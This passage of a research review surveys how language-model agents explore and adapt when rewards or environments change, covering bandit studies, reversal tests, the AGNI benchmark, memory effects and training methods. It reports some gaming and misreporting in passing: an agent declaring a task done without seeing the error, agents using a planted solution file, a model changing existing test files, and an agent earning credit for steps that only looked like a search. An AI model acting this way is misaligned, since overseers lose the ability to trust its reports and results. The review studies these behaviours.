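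How many failures it takes before an agent switches actions depends on the tasks it was trained on. Suppose one of two actions succeeds 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Each success multiplies the odds that the chosen action is the better one by four, and each failure divides them by four. After 40 successes and 10 failures, the odds are 4³⁰ to 1. If the success rates then swap, an agent trained on tasks that never change needs about 50 more tries before the odds are even again.

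Now suppose that during training the actions swapped with a probability of 2 percent at each step. Because a swap could have just happened, the odds that the favored action is still the better one never exceed about 37 to 1. Even after a long run of successes, three failures in a row make the other action the better choice. The two agents can respond differently to identical histories because they learned in training to rely on past results for different lengths of time.

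Language models receive the history as text, such as a list of past choices and their results. Most were never trained on bandits this way. They may have learned a similar ability from other text and tasks, but nobody chose the rate of change implicit in their choices.

### When old evidence is no longer true

In a task that never changes, a longer history gives an agent more evidence. Run and Ding argue that the main difficulty in a changing task is deciding which parts of the history still apply. They call an item in the context valid if reading it leads to better decisions than ignoring it. By this definition, a record of 200 successful writes to /workspace becomes harmful when the folder becomes read-only, and useful again if someone restores write access. Because an old record can become useful again, its age alone is a poor guide to whether an agent should ignore it.

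The format of the history also matters. After 200 successes and then three failures, a full log ends with three error messages in a row. A summary gives a success rate of 98.5 percent, which almost completely hides the change. An agent that reads only such averages has the same problem as the bandit algorithms that never forget old results.

Run and Ding add that a frozen agent's failure after a change doesn't prove that the model is too weak. Its training may never have included a case in which old evidence became wrong, or the software around it may have supplied the wrong part of the history.

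### Training language models on bandits

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that reward training can reduce exploration within a context. They trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 on bandits, mostly with five actions. Before each choice, the model read how often it had tried each action and that action's average reward. It then wrote out its reasoning and named an action. Each training run lasted 50 choices and used a new bandit.

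They used PPO with three different rewards:

- The original reward was whatever the bandit paid, including its random noise.
- The strategic reward removed the noise. It was (μ(a) − μ_min) / (μ_max − μ_min), where μ(a) is the true average reward of the chosen action. The best action therefore scored 1 and the worst 0.
- The algorithmic reward was 1 if the model chose the same action as the UCB algorithm would have chosen from the same history, and 0 otherwise.

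They also fine-tuned a copy of the model on 32,000 worked examples of UCB calculations. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on 64 bandits with 300 choices each. The last column counts suffix failures, defined here as runs in which the agent never chose the best action from choice 150 on.

| Agent | Average reward | Chose the best action | Chose the action with the highest average so far | Suffix failures, of 64 runs |
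|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0 |
| Original reward | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 3 |
| Strategic reward | 1.01 | 81.1% | 95.8% | 4 |
| Algorithmic reward | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 6 |
| Worked examples | 1.05 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 4 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 3 |
| Always takes the highest average | 1.01 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 16 |

All four kinds of training raised the average reward but also produced runs in which the model abandoned the best action. The untrained model made many poor choices but never permanently stopped choosing the best action. After training, the model tended to choose the best action either almost always or hardly ever in a given run.

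The trained versions differ by only a few failed runs, and the one trained on the original reward failed as often as UCB. The difference from the untrained model is firmer, since the trained versions together failed in 17 of 256 runs and the untrained model failed in none of 64.

Early commitment can raise average reward because exploration lowers reward in every run, while a wrong commitment lowers it in only a few. Suppose a careful agent spends ten extra choices per run on worse actions, losing 1 each time. A hasty agent skips these tests, but in 8 percent of runs it gets stuck on an action that earns 0.5 less per choice than the best one. Over 50 choices, the careful agent loses 10 in every run. The hasty agent loses 25 in each run where it gets stuck, but only 2 on average. It stays ahead on average in any run shorter than 250 choices.

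Rewarding the model for copying UCB didn't prevent this. UCB takes the action with the highest average in 83 percent of its first 50 choices and 95 percent of all 300. A model can therefore collect most of the imitation reward by taking that action and ignoring the rarer choices UCB makes to explore.

The model's written reasoning shows what it learned instead. In 98 percent of its explanations, the version trained with the algorithmic reward used this score:

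Q(a) + C × √(ln(n(a) + 1) / n(a))

Here Q(a) is the action's average reward, n(a) is the number of times the model has tried it, and C is a constant. The UCB formula, which the model was meant to copy, uses ln(t) instead of ln(n(a) + 1), where t is the total number of choices so far. With C = 0.5, an action tried twice gets a UCB bonus of 0.54 after 10 choices and 0.84 after 300, so UCB eventually tests it again. In the learned formula, the bonus stays at 0.37 until the model tries the action again. Early in training, the model wrote the correct formula but miscalculated it, and later it switched to the greedier version.

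The bandits never changed in these tests, so the tests show a loss of exploration but not how the model would respond to a reversal. But the learned formula suggests that the model would miss an improvement in a neglected action, as a value learner that takes no random actions does.

The results also depended on model size and training method. The 3-billion-parameter model didn't improve with the strategic reward, but it did learn with UCB as a teacher. The copies trained on worked examples followed UCB more closely but were more fragile. A copy trained only on rewards of 0 and 1 made systematic arithmetic errors when rewards were negative, and then often didn't follow its own calculations.

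### Models that repeat a losing choice

The rigidity index comes from a two-armed study in which Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 without any extra training. The model played a space explorer choosing between Planet X and Planet Y. It read a list of all its earlier trips and answered with a single letter, so it could not reason in writing. Each condition had 200 runs of 100 trials.

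When both planets gave a reward 25 percent of the time, the models still soon settled on one. At a temperature of zero (strict decoding), DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched planets after only 3 percent of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9 percent. In at least 90 percent of runs, each model chose one planet at least 80 percent of the time. The models almost always began with planet X, and an early reward there often kept them choosing it.

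When X paid off 75 percent of the time and Y 25 percent, the models switched after 2, 1 and 10 percent of losses. In their best settings they earned about 73 or 74 rewards per 100 trials, close to the 75 that always choosing X would earn on average. X was also the planet they tended to pick first, so the test doesn't show how well they would have found the better planet in the other position.

The agents lost almost no reward by rarely switching planets in either condition. When the planets were equal, every sequence of choices earned the same on average, and when X was better, staying on it after a loss was correct. Switching so rarely would lose them much reward only if the better planet changed.

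Wang and colleagues fitted a simple value learner to the choices. Its learning rate was between 0.09 and 0.22 with equal planets and between 0.17 and 0.33 with unequal ones. Its inverse temperature, which measures how consistently it picks the option it values more, was almost always near 5, the upper limit of the fit. They conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically.

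This explanation seems incomplete. If X has a stored value of 0.25 and Y a value of zero, a learner with an inverse temperature of 5 still chooses Y 22 percent of the time. DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched far less often than that. They probably also tended to repeat their last choice regardless of its value, which the fitted learner leaves out. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a term for this tendency in future work.

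Raising the temperature doesn't fix the problem, because temperature changes the probabilities without regard to what the agent has learned. A temperature of 2 turns a 99/1 preference into roughly 91/9, whether the agent has just won or lost. Gemini-2.5's total reward fell from 74 to 50 per 100 trials, and 50 is what picking planets at random would earn. Invalid answers can account for only about two of the 24 lost rewards.

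### Models on rewards that reverse

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) ran a reversal test on Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. One option paid off 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and these odds swapped after trial 50. Over 32 runs, Centaur shifted only weakly towards the option that had become better. In some runs it never switched, and in others it chose roughly at random throughout.

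Llama 3.1-70B, without the training on human choices, reversed more clearly than Centaur, even though Centaur's training data included a task with several reversals. Llama was worse at predicting the next choice when given someone else's history, but a model can predict choices well without being able to adapt. If a person switches on 10 of 100 trials, a rule that always predicts a repeat is right 90 percent of the time, yet it would never switch if it had to make the choices itself. The benchmark for the reversal was a simulated value learner, so the test doesn't measure how far Centaur fell short of people.

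A newer test, from November 2026, gives mixed results. Hou (2026), in *S1CogBench*, tested small models that make quick decisions without writing out their reasoning. One task was a two-armed bandit in which the better arm reversed several times during each of ten runs. Three models adapted:

| Model | Chose the better arm, first five trials after a reversal | Chose the better arm, trials 15 to 19 |
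|---|---|---|
| Intern-Decision | 42.0% | 91.3% |
| Jev | 36.7% | 85.0% |
| Nox | 55.3% | 82.7% |

Four others chose the better arm on 43 to 55 percent of the later trials, about the rate expected from chance. Minitaur, a smaller model trained on the same human choices as Centaur, chose the same arm on all 800 trials.

The probability Minitaur gave to its favourite arm varied from 0.56 to 0.93. Because it stayed above one half and the test always carried out the more likely choice, Minitaur never switched arms. Sampling choices at random from these probabilities would have produced some switches. Whether a frozen agent looks rigid can therefore depend on how the software turns its probabilities into actions.

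Intern-Decision was fine-tuned from Qwen3.5-4B, which chose the better arm on only 55 percent of the later trials. Training can therefore improve or weaken a frozen model's response to a reversal. The test has no human data, and the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because each model had ten runs.

Hou also used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player works out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number. The rule changes without warning. People were right 50 percent of the time, while the seven open models scored between 25 and 32 percent. Guessing would score about 25 percent. Nox kept applying the old rule on 33 percent of trials, compared with 7 percent for people.

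Larger models with time to reason did much better. On 74 decisions from two people's sessions, Claude models scored 64 to 66 percent and the open models 19 to 43 percent. The sample is small, and Hou obtained the answers in different ways, but the result shows that a model can learn from feedback in a text version of the task. Hou didn't run the Claude models on the reversing bandit.

### How people respond to change

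Real rewards often drift gradually instead of swapping at once. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, gave language models a task that 31 people had completed in an earlier study. It has four actions, whose average rewards start at 20, 40, 60 and 80. Each average drifts randomly while tending back towards 50, and its expected distance from 50 halves about every 42 rounds. After the first 42 rounds, the expected gap between the two actions that started highest has shrunk from 20 points to about 10. Over 300 rounds, the ranking of the actions can change repeatedly.

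Zhang and colleagues fitted a model in which the probability of each action is proportional to

exp(β × [Q + φS + ρR])

Q is the action's estimated value and S is the uncertainty about that value, which grows while the agent leaves the action untried. R is 1 for the action the agent chose last time and 0 for the others. A positive φ means the agent seeks out actions it knows little about, and a positive ρ means it tends to repeat its last choice. A low β makes all its choices more random.

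People came closest to the reward they would have earned by always choosing the best action. They had a positive φ, so they tended to check on uncertain actions, and they also tended to repeat their last choice. An agent can therefore tend to repeat its choices and still adapt well, as long as it sometimes checks the alternatives most likely to have changed.

Models without built-in reasoning, such as GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, chose more randomly than people did. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to avoid uncertain actions (φ stayed negative) even when Zhang and colleagues asked them to think aloud. Models with built-in reasoning lost much less reward, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came closest to people. But reasoning didn't lead models to check uncertain actions effectively in this task, although it did in a simpler one with two actions and fixed rewards. Changing the temperature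 made no systematic difference.

People also respond to surprise itself. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) offered people and models a safe option that always paid 0 and a risky one with a 90% chance of paying 1 and a 10% chance of losing 10. After every choice, they showed both options' payoffs.

After a loss of 10, people who had taken the risk switched 33 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent after an ordinary gain. People who had played safe also switched more often, 58 percent of the time compared with 48 percent, even though this meant choosing the option that had just produced the loss. Caution alone therefore doesn't explain the switching. Surprise made people change course in either direction. This can reduce their reward in a stable task, but after a real change it would make them try alternatives.

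Horowitz and Plonsky report that GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash didn't show this effect, but they don't give the models' figures. The models mostly chose whichever option had paid more on the previous trial. This rule matched 78 to 91 percent of their choices, depending on the model and how it received its history, but only 67 percent of people's. After a rare large loss, the models avoided the risky option for one trial and then largely went back to it.

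Such a strong reaction to the latest result seems to contradict the rigidity that Wang and colleagues found. One likely reason for the difference is that Horowitz and Plonsky showed the models what the other option would have paid, so a model could see that it had just done better without choosing it. In the planet task, a loss on X gave no information about Y. The two studies also used different models and prompts. Together they suggest that a frozen model may switch readily when the context shows that another option is better, but still fail to explore when that information is missing.

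### Did reward training cause the rigidity?

For most of these models, nobody can tell why they repeat their choices. Commercial models go through several stages of training, and a test of the finished product can't separate the effects of each stage. A model might repeat its choices because of reward training, because repetition is common in ordinary text, or because the prompt lists one option first and allows only a one-letter answer.

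Comparisons that vary the training give mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that models lost the best action more often after reward training, but also after training on worked examples without reward. Centaur's training, also by imitation, weakened its response to a reversal, whereas Intern-Decision's training was associated with a stronger response. The outcome seems to depend on which behaviour the training favours, and reward training seems to be one of several ways to make a model commit early. A direct test would run the models from *When Greedy Wins*, before and after training, on a task whose rewards reverse halfway through.

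These tasks are also much simpler than real work. The agent chooses from two to five actions, all listed in advance, and sees each result as a number or as success or failure. In real work, an agent whose command fails usually has to think of the alternatives itself. Several of the models are also old, and weaknesses in GPT-4o mini may not carry over to current models.

### What an instruction can change

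Ye's reversal test, with three interchangeable groups of tools, covers more capable models from 2026 and a more realistic setting. The agent kept its full history, but a failed call returned only a message that it had failed. The first three columns of the table show the share of turns on which the agent completed its task after the first branching point. The last two show how often it left out the reliable group when that group had never been reliable before.

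| Model | Completed, no change | Completed, earlier group works again | Completed, new group works | Missed new group, usual prompt | Missed new group, added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 61% | 52% |

All four models did better when the change brought back a group that had worked before than when it required a new one. This fits an agent that relies on its record of past successes. That record helps when an old solution works again, but it doesn't support an option that has never worked.

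The added instruction told the agent to reuse the tool that had succeeded most recently and to switch groups after a failure. With only three groups, an agent that follows this rule and doesn't return to a group that has just failed will find the reliable one after at most two failures. With this instruction, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro never missed the new group, so they could already do the necessary search with frozen weights, but the usual prompt didn't elicit it. MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite improved little or not at all, and Ye suggests that they may need further training or outside control. Ye ran each model only eight times with the added instruction.

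## Tool-using agents when a working strategy fails

In September 2026, Singh and colleagues tested agents that have to think of the alternatives themselves. Their pipeline, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), takes a task an agent can already do, finds a condition the agent assumes will hold, and changes that condition without warning.

### How AGNI breaks a working strategy

AGNI starts from terminal tasks that come with a reference solution and automatic tests. The model GPT-5.5 plays every role in the pipeline:

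1. It attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. It reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them, such as where a file is, which commands exist, which folders are writable or how a program behaves.
3. It proposes changes that would make one of these assumptions false, builds the changed environment and writes a solution that works there.
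4. AGNI runs both solutions. The new one has to pass the tests and the old one has to fail.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight more times and has to succeed at least once. AGNI drops the task if a successful attempt never dealt with the change, or if any attempt cheated.

The agent's instructions and the standard for success stay the same. In a third version of each task, the instructions also state what has changed, without advice on what to do about it. The success rates on the three versions give two measures:

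adaptation gap = P(original) − P(changed)

disclosure gain = P(disclosed) − P(changed)

Suppose an agent solves 80 percent of the original tasks and 50 percent of the changed ones, but 70 percent of the changed ones when it is told about the change. The adaptation gap is 30 points and the disclosure gain is 20, so disclosure recovers two thirds of the loss.

The table shows results on 140 pairs of tasks from Endless Terminals, the easiest of three sets for most models.

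| Model | Original | Changed | Gap in points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 34% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 63% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 51% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 63% |

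A model's performance on the original tasks is a poor guide to its performance after the change. GPT-5.4-mini did better than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but about 12 points worse on the changed ones. The drop in points can also mislead, because a model with a low original score has fewer points to lose. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, Mistral-Large-3 fell from 21.1 to 6.9 percent, which is only about 14 points but two thirds of its successes.

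AGNI keeps only changes that defeat a known solution, so these figures don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. The changes also aren't specific to GPT-5.5's way of working, since across all three sets, every model ran into the changed component in at least 90 percent of its attempts.

Telling the agent what had changed recovered 71.7 percent of the gap on average, and between 59.2 and 82.1 percent for individual models. The weights were frozen throughout, so the models could close most of the gap without further training once they had a sentence describing the change in their context.

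### Noticing, diagnosing and revising

To find out where the other runs went wrong, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of every run on a changed task. An agent recognises the change when it treats a result as unexpected, diagnoses the change when it identifies the cause well enough to act on it, and revises its strategy when a different method gets past the obstacle.

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6 and 80.0 percent of runs. GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5 percent of all runs and made a successful revision in 77.5 percent, compared with 55.3 and 47.1 percent for Grok-4.20. Most of Grok-4.20's failures therefore came after it had recognised the change, while most of GPT-5.5's were runs in which it never did.

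An agent can miss a change if it never does anything that would reveal it. In one task, the agent had to build a login service, and AGNI had added a setting that made the finished program crash on startup. One GPT-5.5 run launched the program, read the error and fixed the setting. Another checked only that the program file existed and declared the task complete without ever seeing the error.

The table shows what agents did after a strategy failed. A retry means repeating that strategy or trying a superficial variation of it.

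| Model | Runs with a retry | Chance that a retry follows a retry | Success after revising with a diagnosis | Success after revising without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 9% | 96% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 50% | 86% | 59% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.1% | 6% | 87% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.4% | 10% | 86% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8% | 40% | 64% | 22% |
| Grok-4.20 | 40.7% | 45% | 64% | 20% |
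| Mistral-Large-3 | 28.1% | 35% | 57% | 16% |

GPT-5.4-mini rarely retried, but when it did, its next step was another retry half the time. This fits its run in the nohup example, where it kept issuing the blocked command. Kimi-2.6 retried in slightly more runs but almost never twice in a row.

Every model succeeded more often when it had found the cause before switching methods. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, because a change that is easy to diagnose is probably also easy to fix. The labels also have a weakness, because GPT-5.5 assigned them knowing what the change was and whether the run had passed.

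More reasoning helped some models. Going from low to high effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's success on the changed tasks from 41.5 to 61.9 percent and narrowed its gap from 44.0 to 32.6 points. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and lost about four points at high effort.

### Evidence that comes without an error

Some of AGNI's changes produce neither an error message nor a drop in reward while the agent is working. In one task, the agent had to count the log-file lines that contained words such as ERROR. AGNI had stored the files in a different text encoding, so an ordinary search returned zero without an error. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspect, inspected the raw bytes and found the encoding. In another, GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspect, but it repeated the search and then reported that the words weren't there. A single run is weak evidence about a model, since the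 weaker model was the one that adapted here.

An April 2026 study by Engländer and colleagues provides a purer case, because nothing goes wrong. They planted a solution file, solution.sh, in the agent's working folder on Terminal-Bench. Depending on the model, the file name appeared in the agent's context in 79 to 81 percent of runs, but the agent opened or ran the file in only 37 to 50 percent. On SWE-Bench, a set of real software bugs, agents saw the file in 53 to 98 percent of runs and used it in 6 to 17 percent.

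Adding a file editor to the basic command line made agents less likely to use a solution they had seen, in every configuration that Engländer and colleagues tested. An unwillingness to cheat could explain part of why agents ignore such solutions, but it would hardly depend on whether they have an editor. The researchers suspect that agents with a dedicated editing tool habitually go straight to editing and look around less. Agents that had to read files through the command line were more likely to investigate what they found.

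Higher reasoning effort also made gpt-oss-120b more likely to use a solution it had seen on Terminal-Bench, from 18 percent of the time at low effort to 46 percent at high effort. Prompts that told agents to explore first also raised scores on the original benchmarks by an average of 2.6 points. Those tasks contained no answer key, so the extra exploration also helped with ordinary tasks.

Together with AGNI's disclosed tasks, these results suggest that agents treat information differently depending on where it appears. A sentence in the instructions recovered most of the lost performance, while an equally useful line in a file listing often had no effect. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, and nobody has yet tested this directly. Moving the same sentence from the instructions into a file would be a simple test.

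### Rules that drift

In October, *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the newer models that have since replaced GPT-5.5. The agents face a series of cases, each described by a list of numbers, and choose one of four actions, from the mildest to the strongest intervention. A hidden rule determines which action is best. Partway through, the rule changes without notice. A new factor replaces one of the factors in the rule, and the effect of a second factor reverses.

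Before each batch of cases, the agent may run probes, which are made-up cases that show the reward for every action. Probes don't count towards its score. After each batch, the software removes the cases and the agent's choices from the context and leaves only the rewards. The agent can therefore notice a change from a fall in reward, but it has to probe to find out what changed.

The main measure, calibrated accuracy, is zero for random choices and 100 percent for perfect ones. "Changes identified" combines how many parts of the change the agent named with how many of its answers were right. The table shows the five best of eight models.

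| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Different probes per run | Old probes repeated after the change | Changes identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88 | 10.3 | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 7.0 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 16.0 | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42 | 5.5 | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | 0.7 | 10.0% |

The six models that had learned the first rule to a useful degree lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. They then recovered part of the loss, but in the last two batches they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their level before the change.

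Repeating an old probe is the most direct test of whether the rule has changed, because any difference in the result must come from the rule. Within a given model, runs that repeated more probes tended to identify more of the change (correlation 0.37). But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated more probes than Gemini 3.8 Flash and identified less of the change, so it may have made poorer use of the results.

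Wang and colleagues then forced the agents to probe before every batch. The number of different probes rose by more than half, and calibrated accuracy fell by 2.0 points. When they instead left the old cases and choices in the context, accuracy rose by 9.4 points on average, so the agents could learn from evidence. Wang and colleagues infer that the agents choose uninformative probes, but they didn't measure probe quality.

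Qwen3.8-27B was an exception. It did worse when it could see the old cases, because it nearly stopped checking for itself and some of those cases came from before the change.

In 36.3 percent of the runs where a comparison was possible, the agent described the rule exactly the same way before and after the change. Agents also seemed to add a new belief more easily than they overturned one that used to be right. In 17.7 percent of runs, they caught both parts of a factor's replacement but missed that a familiar factor now worked in reverse. They did the opposite in only 4.1 percent.

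### Does uncertainty after a tool's reply become a new strategy?

Token entropy responds to new information from the environment. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) measured it in agents that used a search engine or a Python interpreter. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call, and search results raised it more than Python output did.

This rise in entropy might mean that the agent is starting to explore again, or it might reflect only uncertainty about wording. An agent that reads "permission denied" might be equally likely to begin its next thought with "It" or "The" and then send the same failed command either way. *APPO* (2026) makes this point about training methods that branch wherever entropy is high, so it picks branching points by combining entropy with a measure of how much a token affects the likelihood of what follows.

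The pattern also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. *AlphaDiana* (2026) ran one model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, on questions about images. With the OpenClaw harness, entropy peaked at the first tool call and then declined, and the curves for right and wrong answers stayed close together. With OpenCode, the entropy of wrong runs rose until about the fourth call. Long wrong runs had unusually low entropy in OpenCode and unusually high entropy in a third harness.

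*Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts the entropy bonus to the most uncertain tokens after a tool's reply. The bonus therefore applies where the agent interprets new information and doesn't add noise elsewhere. It still rewards uncertainty about tokens, so an agent can earn it by varying its wording without trying a new strategy.

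The AGNI labels describe behaviour instead, and they show that an agent can notice a change without immediately acting on it. After diagnosing a change, GPT-5.5 revised its strategy on the next step 71 percent of the time and retried the failed strategy 5 percent of the time. For Mistral-Large-3, these figures were 27 and 17 percent. Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by stopping an agent just after an error message, sampling a hundred continuations and sorting them by the strategy of the next command. If entropy rises over tokens but not over strategies, the agent is only varying its phrasing.

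### How memory entrenches a response

A frozen agent can carry lessons from one task to the next through its context and stored files, but it can also carry mistakes this way. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 40 tasks in one continuous session and compared the results with those from starting each task fresh. In one session, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped after 130. The script stayed on disk, and the agent reused it in later tasks. For a user with 150 contacts, the script would return an incomplete list and no error.

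Across 1,574 runs, those that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2 percent of the time, compared with 86.7 percent for runs whose scripts checked whether they had fetched everything. The scripts weren't assigned at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of this gap.

All three models in the study explored less in long sessions. On coding tasks, they opened 24 to 32 percent fewer files and started editing sooner. Exploring less was reasonable for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, because they already had information about the code and their success rates fell by less than one point. DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate on the coding tasks fell by about six points. It committed early to broad edits and changed existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times from a fresh start.

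A longer memory didn't solve the problem. When Froger and colleagues let the models keep up to a million tokens of history, all three scored 4.3 to 15.1 points lower on the coding tasks than they did with a fresh start.

Many systems store short lessons instead of the full history, and a wrong lesson can return after it is deleted. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a cycle in which a wrong lesson guides the agent's actions, a record of those actions goes into memory, and the agent later derives the same lesson from that record. Deleting the lesson leaves the record in place. Their evidence for the full cycle consists of associations between older and newer lessons, which are consistent with this account but don't prove it.

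As a remedy, they also tested keeping the records but writing fresh advice for each task and discarding it afterwards. On ALFWorld's household chores, Llama-4-Scout succeeded on 54.7 percent of new tasks when it discarded the advice and 26.7 percent when it stored it. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0 and 92.7 percent. Discarding the advice also did better in an online shopping test, by 12.3 and 6.7 points respectively. These environments never changed, so the damage came from advice that was wrong or too general from the start.

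*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same thing in text games with hidden and often absurd rules. In one game, the player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, not by working hard. In another, the player combines ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an agent that stored rules wrote one against many combinations it had never tried, including one that would have worked. In a separate run, Claude Opus 5 decided after several failures that more valuable gems were impossible, and from then on it made only the ones it knew.

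Agents in these games tended to reuse what had worked. When the same game repeated, the similarity between an agent's consecutive attempts averaged 0.66, compared with 0.54 for people. After an attempt that went worse than the one before, people set a new personal best on the next attempt 33 percent of the time, while agents did so 22 percent of the time.

The people in this comparison were the top three of 21 to 30 players in each game, chosen by their best score. This selection favours players who kept finding improvements, so the difference between the agents and an average player is probably smaller. Newer models have also scored close to the best players. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average peak score of 80.1 and GPT-6 Astra 76.2, compared with 84.3 for the best person in each game and 79.1 for the top three.

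Keeping the full record of past games, without summarising it, worked best for Kimi K3. With full records, its score rose by 16.9 points from early to late attempts, compared with 1.8 points with the rule-storing method. Claude Opus 5, however, scored higher with the rule-storing method than with full records.

Success can mislead an agent. Some agents remembered that a certain menu position had worked and chose it again after the menu changed. The agents that coped best with new versions of a game had worked out why an action succeeded and looked for the same conditions.

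### Training agents to adapt

Ordinary reward training makes an agent better at its tasks without making it more adaptable. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in several ways and tested it on the Endless Terminals pairs. The last column of the table is the success rate on changed tasks divided by the rate on the original ones.

| Training | Original | Changed | Changed ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|
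| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| GRPO on ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| ECHO on ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 38% |
| GRPO, half the tasks changed | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| GRPO, each task in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| The same, with labelled steps | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |

Plain GRPO raised both success rates in the same proportion. ECHO, which also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print, did better even though its training included no changed tasks. This resembles the earlier result in which learning to predict a puzzle's state helped agents more than reward alone.

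Training on changed environments more than doubled GRPO's success rate on new changed tasks, with almost no loss on the original ones. The benefit carried over only slightly to TB-Lite, a harder set, where the success rate on changed tasks rose from 2.7 to 5.0 percent.

In the last row, the agent had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Telling the agent to use these labels raised success on changed tasks from 29.5 to 32.6 percent without further training, and training with the labels raised success to 37.9 percent.

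Rewarding the labelled steps themselves was less successful. One version gave the agent credit for trying new fixes after a failure if it had followed that failure with a step labelled as diagnosing or revising. The agent learned to produce steps that looked like a search, but it didn't find more solutions. The share of failures soon followed by such a step rose from 31.5 to 88.2 percent, while the share of commands that failed rose from 17.0 to 41.2 percent and success on changed tasks dropped to 25.1 percent.

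In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead reward the agent for what it discovers. They list the places, objects and possible actions in each environment, let the agent explore without a task, and reward it for the share of the list it finds. Before any training, Qwen3-4B found an average of 28.5 percent of the list across three environments. After GRPO training that rewarded only task completion, it found 18.8 percent, which is direct evidence that such training can narrow an agent's search of its surroundings.

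Mixing one exploration run into training for every five task runs raised Qwen3-4B's average success from 73.9 to 77.2 percent. Its behavior in failed runs changed more. The share of repeated actions in those runs fell from 63.4 percent with task training alone to 24.9 percent, and the rate of recovery from errors rose from zero to 20.1 percent. The agent trained with exploration also lost less performance when Ye and colleagues moved objects or changed what an action required.

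When an agent was given notes from only ten steps of another agent's exploration, it did worse than with no notes, regardless of how the explorer had been trained.

Agents also need to learn when to explore. Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, let twelve trained agents try extra actions in Android apps before committing to one, and eight of the twelve did worse. Their own method rewards an action by the larger of two quantities:

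max{ q(memory), γ² × q(memory + new observation) }

Here q estimates how useful the agent's exploration plan and notes are for completing the task from its current position, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. γ is squared because the agent needs one step to look and another to use what it saw. If γ is 0.95, the new observation has to make the notes about 11 percent more useful for exploring to be better than acting on them directly. Hua and colleagues report gains of 20 to 60 percent over other methods, with about 30 percent more resources needed to train.

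Froger and colleagues trained an agent inside long sessions, a method they call Seq-RL. They let the untrained model work until its session held about 100,000 tokens, froze that history and trained the model on the next six tasks. Each task's reward also included the results of later ones, so a careless script would lower the agent's reward when a later task reused it.

The agent was trained only on personal-assistant tasks but was also tested on software bugs. On the bugs, its success was 6.0 points lower in long sessions than from a fresh start, compared with a drop of 21.9 points for an agent trained on the same data one task at a time. It also ran tests in 2.7 steps per task instead of about 1.1. The training restored some of the checking that agents tend to drop in long sessions, but the agent still wrote only about half as much text as it did from a fresh start.

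### The cost of searching in a live system

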